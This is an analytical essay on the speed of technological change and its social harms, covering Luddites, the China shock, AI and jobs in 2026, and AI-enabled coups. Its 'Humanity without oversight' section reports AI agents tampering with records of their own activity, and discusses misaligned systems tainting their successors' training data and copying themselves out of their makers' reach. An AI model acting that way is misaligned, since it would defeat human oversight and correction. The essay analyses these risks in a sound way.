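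Allen explained the pause through the supply of capital. New machines raised the return on investment, so a larger share of national income went to profits. Owners saved much of this money and built more mills and machines. By about mid-century they had accumulated enough capital for the new technology, and wages then rose with output. From 1860 to 1900 wages grew by 1.6% a year, faster than output per worker. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) describes the period since the 1970s as a second phase of flat average wages and rising inequality in Britain and America.

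Economic historians dispute the size of the pause. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and estimated that output per worker rose 38% from 1780 to 1840. Estimates of the rise in real wages over the same period range from 12% to 46.5%, and the highest would mean there was no pause. Crafts thinks the higher wage estimates are no more reliable than the lower ones, but he disputes Allen's claim that workers' share of national income fell. Workers spent much of their pay on food, while many of them made goods that were falling in price, such as cotton cloth. Wages could therefore stagnate relative to food prices and still rise relative to the prices of the goods their employers sold. On this basis, Crafts estimates that labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. Profits gained mainly at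 the expense of landowners' rents.

Population growth also makes it harder to blame machines for low pay. Between 1770 and 1820 Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year, more than twice the rate the older economy could have supported without a fall in wages. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. New technology may have prevented a large fall in real wages, even though it did not raise them.

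Whichever series is right, the national change was slow. Output per worker grew by slightly less than 0.4% a year in the six decades after 1770, and at that rate it would take more than 170 years to double. Recent research reviewed in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2021) supports a gradual acceleration rather than a sudden take-off.

Life changed much faster in particular places. Slides on technology and work published by the Bank of England show that Manchester grew from 75,000 people in 1801 to 235,000 in 1841. In the 1810s, life expectancy at birth was 32.5 years in large towns and 43.3 in the countryside. Half a century later, it had risen by about three years in the countryside but only six months in large towns. This is a real case of the problem Vasconcelos and colleagues imagined, in which a city grows faster than its water pipes. Such growth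 killed a great many people but did not bring down the state.

### Luddites and threshing machines

Workers had attacked machines long before the industrial revolution. In 1675 weavers in London burned looms on which one man could supposedly do the work of nearly twenty. The most famous attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, when men who claimed to follow a "Ned Ludd" smashed the frames on which knitters made stockings. According to Knitting Together, they had broken more than 800 frames by some point in 1812. The government sent 12,000 troops and made frame-breaking punishable by death.

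The Luddites were often less hostile to technology than their name now implies. Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that many of the early attacks were a way to put pressure on employers over wages and other grievances. The main waves of machine-breaking coincided with slumps or financial crises, in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830. EBSCO attributes the movement's decline by the end of 1812 partly to the troops and partly to an improving economy. People resented the machines and attacked them, but when they did so seems to have depended mainly on economic hardship.

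The best-measured case is the Swing riots, the largest wave of unrest in English history. They began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties. Many rioters attacked threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. Farm labourers had threshed by hand, which could provide up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. National output per worker was rising slowly, but a labourer could lose most of his winter threshing work as soon as a neighbouring farmer bought a machine.

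In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to locate threshing machines, then matched them with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of parishes with one. After adjusting for population, occupations and location, they found that each recorded machine was associated with about 0.35 to 0.39 additional riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish.

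This comparison alone can't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or some other local condition might have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew more wheat on light soils than on heavy clay. Soil types long predate the disputes over machines, so they can help to isolate the machines' effect. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, but had not had more unrest before 1830.

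By this method, each recorded machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 extra riots. The records missed most machines, which could explain why this figure looks implausibly high beside the first estimate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records caught about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and each real machine led to about 0.7 extra riots. The method could still mislead if wheat farming encouraged riots in another way, for instance by leaving more labourers idle in winter. The lack of earlier unrest on light soils is evidence against this, but it is weak evidence because few riots were recorded before 1830.

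Labourers with other ways to make a living rioted less. Caprettini and Voth found that the link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest manufacturing towns. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are less reliable, but they fit the idea that a shock does more harm to people with no other source of income.

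The role of speed is less clear. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, and by 1791 labourers near London were threatening a farmer over one. The machines spread faster after 1810, but many parishes had used them for decades before anyone attacked them. A poor harvest, wet weather and news of revolutions in France and Belgium all preceded the riots. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) quotes Voth comparing the outbreak to a wildfire. The riots were violent, but the state survived them. The army put them down, and the courts passed 252 death sentences. Two years later Parliament passed the Great Reform Act, which extended the vote, and some economic historians think fear of further unrest helped it pass.

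### The China shock

Imports can displace workers as a new machine does, because both give employers a cheaper way to obtain the same goods. Between 1991 and 2007, imports from China rose from 0.6% to 4.6% of American spending on goods. Economists call the effects of this rise the "China shock". David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson measured them in *The China Syndrome* (2013), now the standard modern study of how local economies cope with sudden change.

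"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper, divided the mainland United States into 722 areas within which most people both live and work. It estimated each area's exposure to Chinese competition from the industries already there, because an area that made furniture faced far more competition than one that made aircraft. American imports could also have risen because American buyers wanted more of certain goods, so the paper used China's sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's growing capacity. An extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points. Competition from China explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007.

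Economists had expected displaced workers to move to other places or industries within a few years. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by the same three economists, found that the shock had stopped growing around 2010 but that the share of people with jobs in the hardest-hit areas was still depressed in 2019. *Places versus People* (2025), by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues, found that total employment in these areas had more than recovered. Much of the recovery came from newcomers to the local workforce, such as young graduates and immigrants, who took jobs in services. Most of the former factory workers did not move into these jobs, so a place can adapt by replacing its workforce while many of the people first hurt never recover.

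The losses also affected politics. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found that areas more exposed to Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates between 2000 and 2016. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018) that British regions with greater exposure voted more heavily to leave the European Union. Such votes are signs of strain, but not in themselves of destabilisation, because elections are a peaceful way to settle conflicts.

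Critics have questioned how well these local comparisons measure effects on the whole country. If a furniture town loses 1,000 more jobs than an aircraft town, the comparison doesn't show whether the aircraft town gained jobs, lost some or stayed the same. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) used a model of the national economy to estimate the overall effect. They attributed the loss of about 550,000 manufacturing jobs to the shock but found that Americans on average gained slightly, mainly from cheaper goods. Zhi Wang and colleagues argued that cheaper Chinese parts had helped enough American firms to raise total employment. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed that studies comparing local areas in this way understate their uncertainty, because distant towns with similar industries tend to suffer the same shocks. The evidence for local manufacturing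 losses remains much stronger than the evidence for any single national figure.

The China shock is a flawed test of speed because areas that faced more imports per worker in a decade faced a larger change as well as a faster one, and the design can't separate the two. *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (Justin Pierce and Peter Schott, 2016) comes closer to testing the effect of speed. Manufacturing had employed around 18 million Americans since 1965, but it lost 18% of its jobs in the six years after March 2001. The fall was steepest in industries where Congress had just removed the threat of a sudden rise in tariffs on Chinese goods. The same industries did not show a similar fall in Europe, which had made no such change in policy.

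American farm employment declined more slowly, but by far more, than any employment economists attribute to China's effect. Farming employed about 40% of the workforce in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Farm families suffered badly at times, particularly in the 1930s, but over a century most of the adjustment could happen between generations, as older farmers retired and their children took other jobs. A furniture worker who lost his job at 50 in 2003 had to adjust within his own working life. But the slower pace was only one of the farm families' advantages, because factories and offices were also hiring during much of the decline.

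### Fast change without collapse

Japan's economy grew by about 9% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, doubling roughly every eight years, and the country remained orderly. West Germany also grew quickly and peacefully. The American Interest argues that clear rules kept these countries stable, and that defeat in the Second World War had already removed the interest groups that might have resisted change. Land reform probably helped too. Governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan gave farmland to former tenants after the war, and Huntington reported that unequal land ownership correlated at about 0.7 with deaths from political violence in mainly agricultural countries.

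Some fast-growing countries were less calm than Japan. South Korea had military coups in 1961 and 1979, and in 1980 its army killed protesters in the city of Gwangju. The state kept functioning throughout, although the people it repressed had little say in what they suffered for the sake of order. In Indonesia, President Suharto kept power through three decades of mostly rapid growth and lost it in 1998, after a financial crisis abruptly ended the boom. His fall fits the evidence that slumps are more dangerous than growth.

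These countries also had the advantage of catching up with others. When Japanese families began to buy cars, their government could study the traffic laws, driving tests and road designs that other countries had spent half a century developing. A country that is among the first to adopt a technology has no such examples to copy. East Asia's experience shows that people can live through very rapid change, but it is weaker evidence that they can invent the rules for it equally fast.

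Governments have also reorganised whole economies within a few years. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 95,000 in 1944. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched their factories to war work. The armed forces grew from under half a million people to about 12 million, then shrank to around 1.6 million by 1947. Unemployment was only 3.9% in 1946, although many economists had feared mass unemployment when the soldiers came home. The government paid for many veterans to go to college, families had savings to spend, and some women left the workforce, often under pressure to make room for men.

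The Covid-19 pandemic gave people far less warning. Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid working days in 2019 and about 60% in the spring of 2020. On 20 March 2020, Britain announced a scheme to pay the wages of idle workers, and it opened to claims one month later. By May it was supporting almost 9 million jobs. American unemployment jumped to nearly 15% in April 2020 but was below 4% by the end of 2021. This speed depended on existing resources such as home internet connections, video-calling software and a tax office with a record of every payroll. Societies adapted much more slowly where they were unprepared, and many schoolchildren fell behind.

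During war and the pandemic, most people agreed on what the emergency was and expected it to end. Governments borrowed enormous sums and told firms what to do. War also created more work than there were people to do it, so the difficulty was moving workers into jobs quickly enough. A technology that removes jobs would instead leave too few jobs for the people who need them, and those who gained from it might not see an emergency.

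### How far the past carries over

Every historical case has a rival explanation. Wages stagnated and the Luddites were active in Britain between 1793 and 1815, but the country was at war with France for most of that time. Russia's 1917 revolution followed years of rapid growth, but it also came in the middle of a catastrophic war. The soil method and the comparison of American areas deal with rival explanations better than a list of revolutions does, but both measure local effects. If imports ruin one town, the rest of the country can still pay the town's pensions and police its streets. Adding up local losses doesn't show when the rest of the country could no longer do so.

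The choice of cases can bias the answer in either direction. Olson looked for growth in countries that had undergone revolutions, while admirers of East Asia start with its successes. The date of the assessment also matters. Huntington named eight countries that combined very fast growth with little or no domestic violence in the 1950s, including the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia. An observer in 1968 would have counted these three as evidence that fast growth is safe, but all of them broke up decades later. Growth had slowed by then, so its earlier speed was probably not the direct cause.

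Future change may differ from past change most in its speed. Japan's growth of 9% a year is close to the fastest that any large country has sustained for a generation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of progress in ten years, which would be far faster. The doubling of AI abilities every few months is not directly comparable with either, because a model's test scores can double without changing what a country produces. History remains a fair guide if AI spreads into everyday use as slowly as the threshing machine did. But if it spreads as fast as home working did in 2020, there are few past examples of a change that was so quick, affected so many trades and was never expected to end.

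The Swing riots and the China shock both suggest that it matters where displaced people can go. A labourer in rural Wiltshire in 1830 had fewer choices than one near Manchester, who could walk to a mill. Caprettini and Voth note that later technologies, such as those that replaced telephone operators, affected small groups fairly gradually, whereas threshing machines took winter work from the largest group of workers in most English counties and created no new skilled jobs for them. A technology that improved quickly at many kinds of work could remove several alternatives at once. A clerk who would once have retrained as a programmer might find programmers losing their jobs in the same year.

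## Who could lose resources or power, and how?

Workers whose skills go out of date are the most familiar losers from rapid change, but companies, regions, states, citizens and humanity as a whole could lose too. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to increase three kinds of risk. AI abilities could outgrow society's capacity to steer and adapt, people could lose control over AI systems, and the checks that stop any one group from dominating the others could fail. Cunningham and colleagues list what rapid AI progress would add to the effects of gradual progress: higher transition costs, institutions that lag behind, uneven progress across fields, power imbalances between firms and between states, and less time to guard against misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers did not intend.

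Both lists contain arguments rather than measurements. Researchers have detailed data from 2026 only on workers, so there is less evidence about larger possible losses.

### Workers who cannot move in time

New technology has usually created jobs as well as destroying them, but the new jobs may come later. Faster change then leaves a larger shortage of jobs. If software removes 1% of a country's jobs every year and replacements take five years to appear, about 5% of jobs at any time have been lost but not yet replaced. At 3% a year, the shortage is about 15%, and a government that can support 5% of workers may not be able to support that many.

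*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that job losses appear before job creation. It uses American census data to compare employment at firms that existed in 1978 with employment at firms that entered their industries later. One possible reason for the delay is that an existing firm can close a post as soon as software can do the work, whereas a new firm needs founders, money and customers before it hires anyone. AI may help people start firms faster, but if it speeds up job losses more than new hiring, more people will be out of work at once.

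The people who wait may not recover even when the country does. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms were still earning about 25% less several years later than they otherwise would have. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that such losses rise with the speed of change, and note that some economists interpret the China shock this way.

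### Young workers in 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and divides occupations into five groups by how much of their work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed groups had at the start, they had 89 at the end, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the other groups. In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

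Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4%, so AI had not caused widespread job losses. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, so those who lost out were typically people who were never hired. Basic pay changed little. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work.

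Economists disagree about why junior hiring fell. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. OPB also reports a New York Fed analysis that found companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) also dates the decline to before ChatGPT's release.

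Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap opened earlier. They also found that it shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and that it is larger in their sample than in national surveys. But by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and the gap kept widening until mid-2026. It also remained after they accounted for remote work. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The timing suggests that something else started the decline in junior hiring, but AI could still have contributed later.

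The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years both for young graduates and for young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. The institute concludes that AI is probably not the main cause of the weak job market. That is reasonable for the job market as a whole, but AI could still have changed which young people employers hired. Unemployment figures also leave out some of the harm, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a café counts as employed.

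The 19% gap can exaggerate the harm. If exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and ten of them move from the first group to the second, the totals become 90 and 110. That is a gap of 18%, although nobody has lost a job. Moves like these may explain part of the result, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. Employment grew in all the older age groups, however, so young workers did fare worse than older ones.

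Employers could start hiring juniors again, but the people they passed over would have missed their first years of experience. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the loss took around ten years to disappear. A graduate could recover from such a delay if her career still existed. But if AI kept moving up from junior to senior work, she might reach each stage just as employers stopped hiring for it.

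### Firms and regions whose assets lose value

A machine, a factory or a piece of software is worth buying only if it lasts long enough to pay for itself. Suppose a machine costs £1 million and earns £200,000 a year. Its owner receives £2 million if it lasts ten years, but only £800,000, a loss of £200,000, if a better machine makes it worthless after four. A buyer who had expected a four-year life could have rented the machine or charged customers more. Acceleration therefore hurts owners more than steady progress at the same speed would, because it shortens the life of things they have already bought.

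Private losses are most likely to become a problem for the whole economy through debt. If the owner borrowed the money, the lender may lose too. One bankrupt printing firm is no threat to a bank, but if thousands of firms in different trades default in the same year, banks may stop lending even to healthy firms.

Regions are also vulnerable because their houses, roads and schools can't move. In the early 1980s, Kodak employed about 60,000 people in and around Rochester, New York, mainly to make film and related products. Digital cameras destroyed most of that business, and by the time Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, it employed fewer than 7,000 people there. Total employment in the area had still grown, partly because universities, hospitals and smaller technology firms had three decades to hire more people. If Kodak had shrunk as much in three years, its former employees would have had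 to sell their houses at the same time, with few buyers.

If progress speeds up first in programming and mathematics, a software company's code might lose its value within months while a port or a quarry keeps earning as before. Cunningham and colleagues add that a small difference in technical skill between AI companies could become a large difference in what their systems can do.

A factory that new technology has made worthless rarely regains its value, but a government can compensate the owners and workers if the technology has made the country richer. The other losses are harder to make up for with money.

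### Why attack can outpace defence

Even if AI helps attackers and defenders equally with computer work, defenders could end up worse off when defence also depends on physical work. Chan and colleagues note that both sides of a cyberattack work mainly with software, so defence may keep pace. Defending against a disease takes much more physical work than the attack does. Drawing on a report by the research organisation RAND, they contrast viruses, which copy and spread themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to each patient. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about a million in 100 days. Vaccinating a million people takes at least a million doses and as many appointments.

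However, faster design doesn't automatically favour the attacker. Suppose an attacker needs a year to design a virus, and defenders need a year to design a vaccine and another to make and deliver it. If AI cuts both design times to one month, the defenders can finish in 13 months instead of 24, so they are better off against any single virus. But the attacker can now design twelve viruses in the year it takes to make and deliver one vaccine. Unless the defenders have enough factories and nurses to make and deliver several vaccines at once, the threats will accumulate.

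The example assumes that design is the attacker's main difficulty. An attacker also needs equipment and practical skill to grow the virus and keep it alive, but only for a first batch. Chan and colleagues add that the order of inventions matters. A model that can help design a virus might reach the public before its makers have reliable safeguards against misuse. A society could replenish its vaccine stocks after an attack, but it could not undo the deaths or make people forget how to build the weapon.

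Even in software, attackers may have the advantage because companies need time to test and install repairs, as the backlog from Project Glasswing showed. In other fields, faster progress could help defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues note that this could make relations between states more stable.

### States and the incentive to strike first

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, especially in cyberspace. Their central estimates show how the lead could grow. Suppose two states follow the same path, but one is always four and a half months behind. If software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, the leader's software is always twice as efficient as the follower's. If each doubling instead takes 76% as long as the one before, the leader's efficiency advantage keeps growing even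 though the delay stays the same.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage, steady progress | Leader's advantage, accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 9 | 2 times | 2.6 times |
| 13.5 | 2 times | 4.8 times |
| 17 | 2 times | about 25 times |

The last figure is very sensitive to the assumptions, because the equation used to calculate it approaches infinity less than two months later. The follower might also steal the leader's software, or catch up by using open models that anyone can download. Software that is 25 times as efficient does not make a state 25 times as powerful, because submarines still take years to build and a rival with nuclear weapons can retaliate unless the leader can disable nearly all of them.

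Fear of such a lead could be dangerous even if the lead never appeared. Chan and colleagues, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warn that rivals might attack, or threaten to, before the leader pulls too far ahead. The political scientist Robert Powell explained the general problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006): a state that is gaining power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. If the shift is slow, the rising state can offer its rival enough each year to make peace worthwhile. For example, a war might cost the rival 10% of what it has at stake. A small concession is then enough if the rival expects to lose 2% this year, but if it expects to lose 50%, even a very generous offer may look worse than fighting now.

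Speed is therefore central to this danger, and so is secrecy, because a government that can't see into another country's data centres may assume the worst. A government might also be tempted to sabotage a rival's computing centre, because this could delay the rival without killing many people, but the rival might still treat it as an act of war.

History gives some grounds for both fear and reassurance. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 because it expected Iraq to use it to develop a bomb. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, although some Americans, including von Neumann, favoured a preventive war. A lead in AI might also be temporary, unless the leader used it to stop anyone else from catching up.

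### Citizens whose institutions a small group captures

A few people usually can't seize a country without soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out their orders. An attempted coup by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops did not storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security services, and that those people can refuse to cooperate.

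AI could remove this check in stages. Early on, a small group with secret or privileged access to the best systems could use them to find opponents' weaknesses or to persuade key decision-makers. Later, once machines did much of the work of the police, the army and the civil service, the group would need fewer people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues make this point, citing *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The group might be a government that wants to stay in power, or people inside a company that builds the systems.

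Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions. Suppose a president has much better AI than the courts, the opposition and the press, but only for six months. That may be long enough to replace senior judges and rewrite the election rules. The opposition would have equally good AI by the next election, but it could no longer win. If the technology advanced more slowly, rivals would have more time to obtain the same tools, and judges would have more time to rule on how the president may use them.

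A sudden acceleration of technology could give someone the opportunity to seize power, but automation would make the resulting regime last. Dictatorships have often ended because officers changed sides, crowds filled the streets or a ruler's successor chose to reform. Automated surveillance could help a regime break up protests before they grew, and an automated army would have no officers to change sides. Such a regime would be hard to remove even if the technology had taken decades to develop.

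### Humanity without oversight

Chan and colleagues fear that as companies hand over more of their research to AI, staff will lose the opportunity and the expertise to notice problems. Companies could have other AI systems check the work, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable.

Faster research would give people less time to catch a fault before it spread. A misaligned AI system that helps build its successor could pass on its aims, for example by tampering with the successor's training data. If staff need six months to discover such a fault, a company that trains a new model every six months may have one successor that inherited it, while a company that trains one every two weeks may have thirteen. People would also check a shrinking share of the work. Reviewers who can check 1,000 changes a week can cover everything when AI makes 1,000, but only 1% when it makes 100,000.

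An AI system might also escape its makers' control by moving to other computers. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's agents even tried to tamper with records of their own activity during the Hugging Face incident. More capable systems might keep copies of themselves running on computers their makers could not find, and work together against human interests. Chan and colleagues think the outcome could be as bad as human extinction.

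While a company controls the computers, it can switch off a faulty model and go back to an older one. Once copies are running on machines that nobody can identify, that may no longer be possible. Even then, extinction would not follow unless the escaped systems had goals incompatible with human survival and were powerful enough to achieve them. The incident is evidence that agents will exceed their limits, but not that they would have such goals or such power. More time would help only with faults that people can learn to detect. If no test could reveal a model's real aims, slower progress would delay the danger without removing it.

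### Can people lose power without a sudden step?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose the ability to direct its own future even if AI improves gradually and each system does roughly what its user asks. They reason that economies, states and cultures mostly serve people because they need people. People influence these systems visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people in these roles.

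In the United States, consumers do about 70% of all spending, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI takes over most work, workers will lose much of that income, and companies will have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a "rentier state", which can fund itself from oil and so depends less on its people.

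People could lose power without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to a faster competitor, and a government that keeps people in charge of its army may fear a rival that does not. Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

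Owning shares might not be enough to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth and power when the industrial revolution began but gradually lost influence to entrepreneurs. Many aristocratic families stayed rich, so their paper would call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even food and shelter, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

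The theory probably overstates how much political power depends on labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Norway has received large oil revenues since the 1970s and remains a democracy, perhaps because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. Neither example is conclusive, since pensioners have relatives whose work the state needs, and most Norwegian adults still have jobs and pay taxes. But both suggest that people can keep rights they secured while they were economically useful.

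If Kulveit and colleagues are right, speed is only part of the problem. The loss they describe depends mainly on how far the change goes, and would still occur if it took fifty years. Slow change could even make people less alert, because there would be no single crisis to resist. In their simplified model, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers might take their rising pay as proof that they had nothing to fear.

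Speed still matters in their account, because faster change leaves regulators behind and gives people less time to learn to resist new forms of manipulation. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so people would stop being needed sooner. A slower pace would give citizens more years in which they could effectively threaten to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders. They would have to secure their position during those years, because such threats would have little effect by the end of the process.

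## What limits how large the shocks could be?

Most of the losses described so far would be worst if people put new AI abilities to use as soon as companies developed them. Several factors are likely to delay adoption or limit the damage. Some make a shock less likely, while others slow it down, make it smaller or make it easier to recover from.

### Using takes longer than inventing

People usually need much longer to make good use of a technology than to invent it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect profound effects, but over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, users have to learn what the products are good for, and firms, professions and laws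 have to adapt. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention.

Electricity shows how long the later steps can take. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely affected measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They also had to hire and train people differently and give workers more freedom, and they learned how only by trying.

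Adoption can take even longer where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they already suspect an infection. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of programs that predict how people will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

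If AI spreads as gradually as electricity did, even a sudden acceleration in AI research would take time to reach most people. This would limit the speed of a shock more than its final size, since electricity eventually changed almost every factory.

### How fast is AI spreading?

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in the eight months to August 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it instead keeps growing by the same proportion each month, that will take less than three years. Neither pace is slow by historical standards, but the survey counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI.

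Programmers took up AI earlier than most people, so their work gives some idea of what happens after people adopt it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only about 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. Someone still has to decide what to build and test the code, and customers have to want the product. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value because they leave out programs that firms write for their own use, but the gap between coding activity and releases is what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

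By other measures, adoption looks much faster. By August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% who had used a personal computer three years after the first mass-market models. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. Use has spread even faster inside the AI companies, as Anthropic's figures for AI-written code showed.

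Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The 40% of adults who had used AI did so for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, and trying a chatbot costs nothing, while a computer was a major purchase. The figures for doctors are even harder to reconcile, almost certainly because the surveys measured different things. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, cites a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. For adaptation, hours of use and changes in output matter more than the number of people with an account.

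### Who sets the pace?

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, although the boldest determine how soon AI affects society. Hospitals and courts may wait decades to adopt AI, but the project is mainly concerned with AI companies, politicians and their staff, and armed forces. A few early users in these groups could change a country before most firms had finished testing the technology.

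The boldest users of a technology matter most for some kinds of harm but not others. A single criminal group with a new tool can attack a hospital that has not yet adopted it. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. For jobs, however, the typical employer matters more. If one firm in twenty replaces half its staff and the others change nothing, about 2.5% of jobs disappear. Bold firms could then take customers from cautious ones, but they would need time to grow.

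The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he accepts that AI has so far affected employment like any other major technology, because American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average. He worries much more about cyberattacks, biological weapons, and abilities that surprise even the companies that build the models.

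AI companies are the hardest case for the diffusion argument, because they face few legal obstacles to using their own products. The Second Thoughts post *Lab vs. Life* identifies the central disagreement between the two views as whether researchers could develop superhuman AI in near isolation, or whether progress depends on what people learn from using each version in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves, so a better design would not remove them. For example, improving a bank's software does not make its regulator work faster. But they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better one.

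They also expect AI to take over more of AI research gradually, with no single moment when the loop begins. The AI Futures Project agrees, but doesn't find this reassuring, because progress can speed up gradually and still become very fast.

### Factories, power and experiments

Even a firm that wants to expand immediately needs buildings, machines and electricity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI that could broadly replace human labour would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years, but at 30% a year it would double in less than three.

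They identified three forces that could cause this. First, countries can build more machines but can't quickly raise more workers, which has held growth back. If firms could buy AI workers as they buy machines, both would increase together, and better technology would raise output further. Second, the number of AI workers could grow very rapidly. Third, automation might produce a large one-off gain in a short time. If it eventually made output ten times as large, growth would average about 26% a year if the gain took ten years, but less than 5% a year if it took fifty. Slow adoption would therefore greatly weaken the third force, even if AI could do every job.

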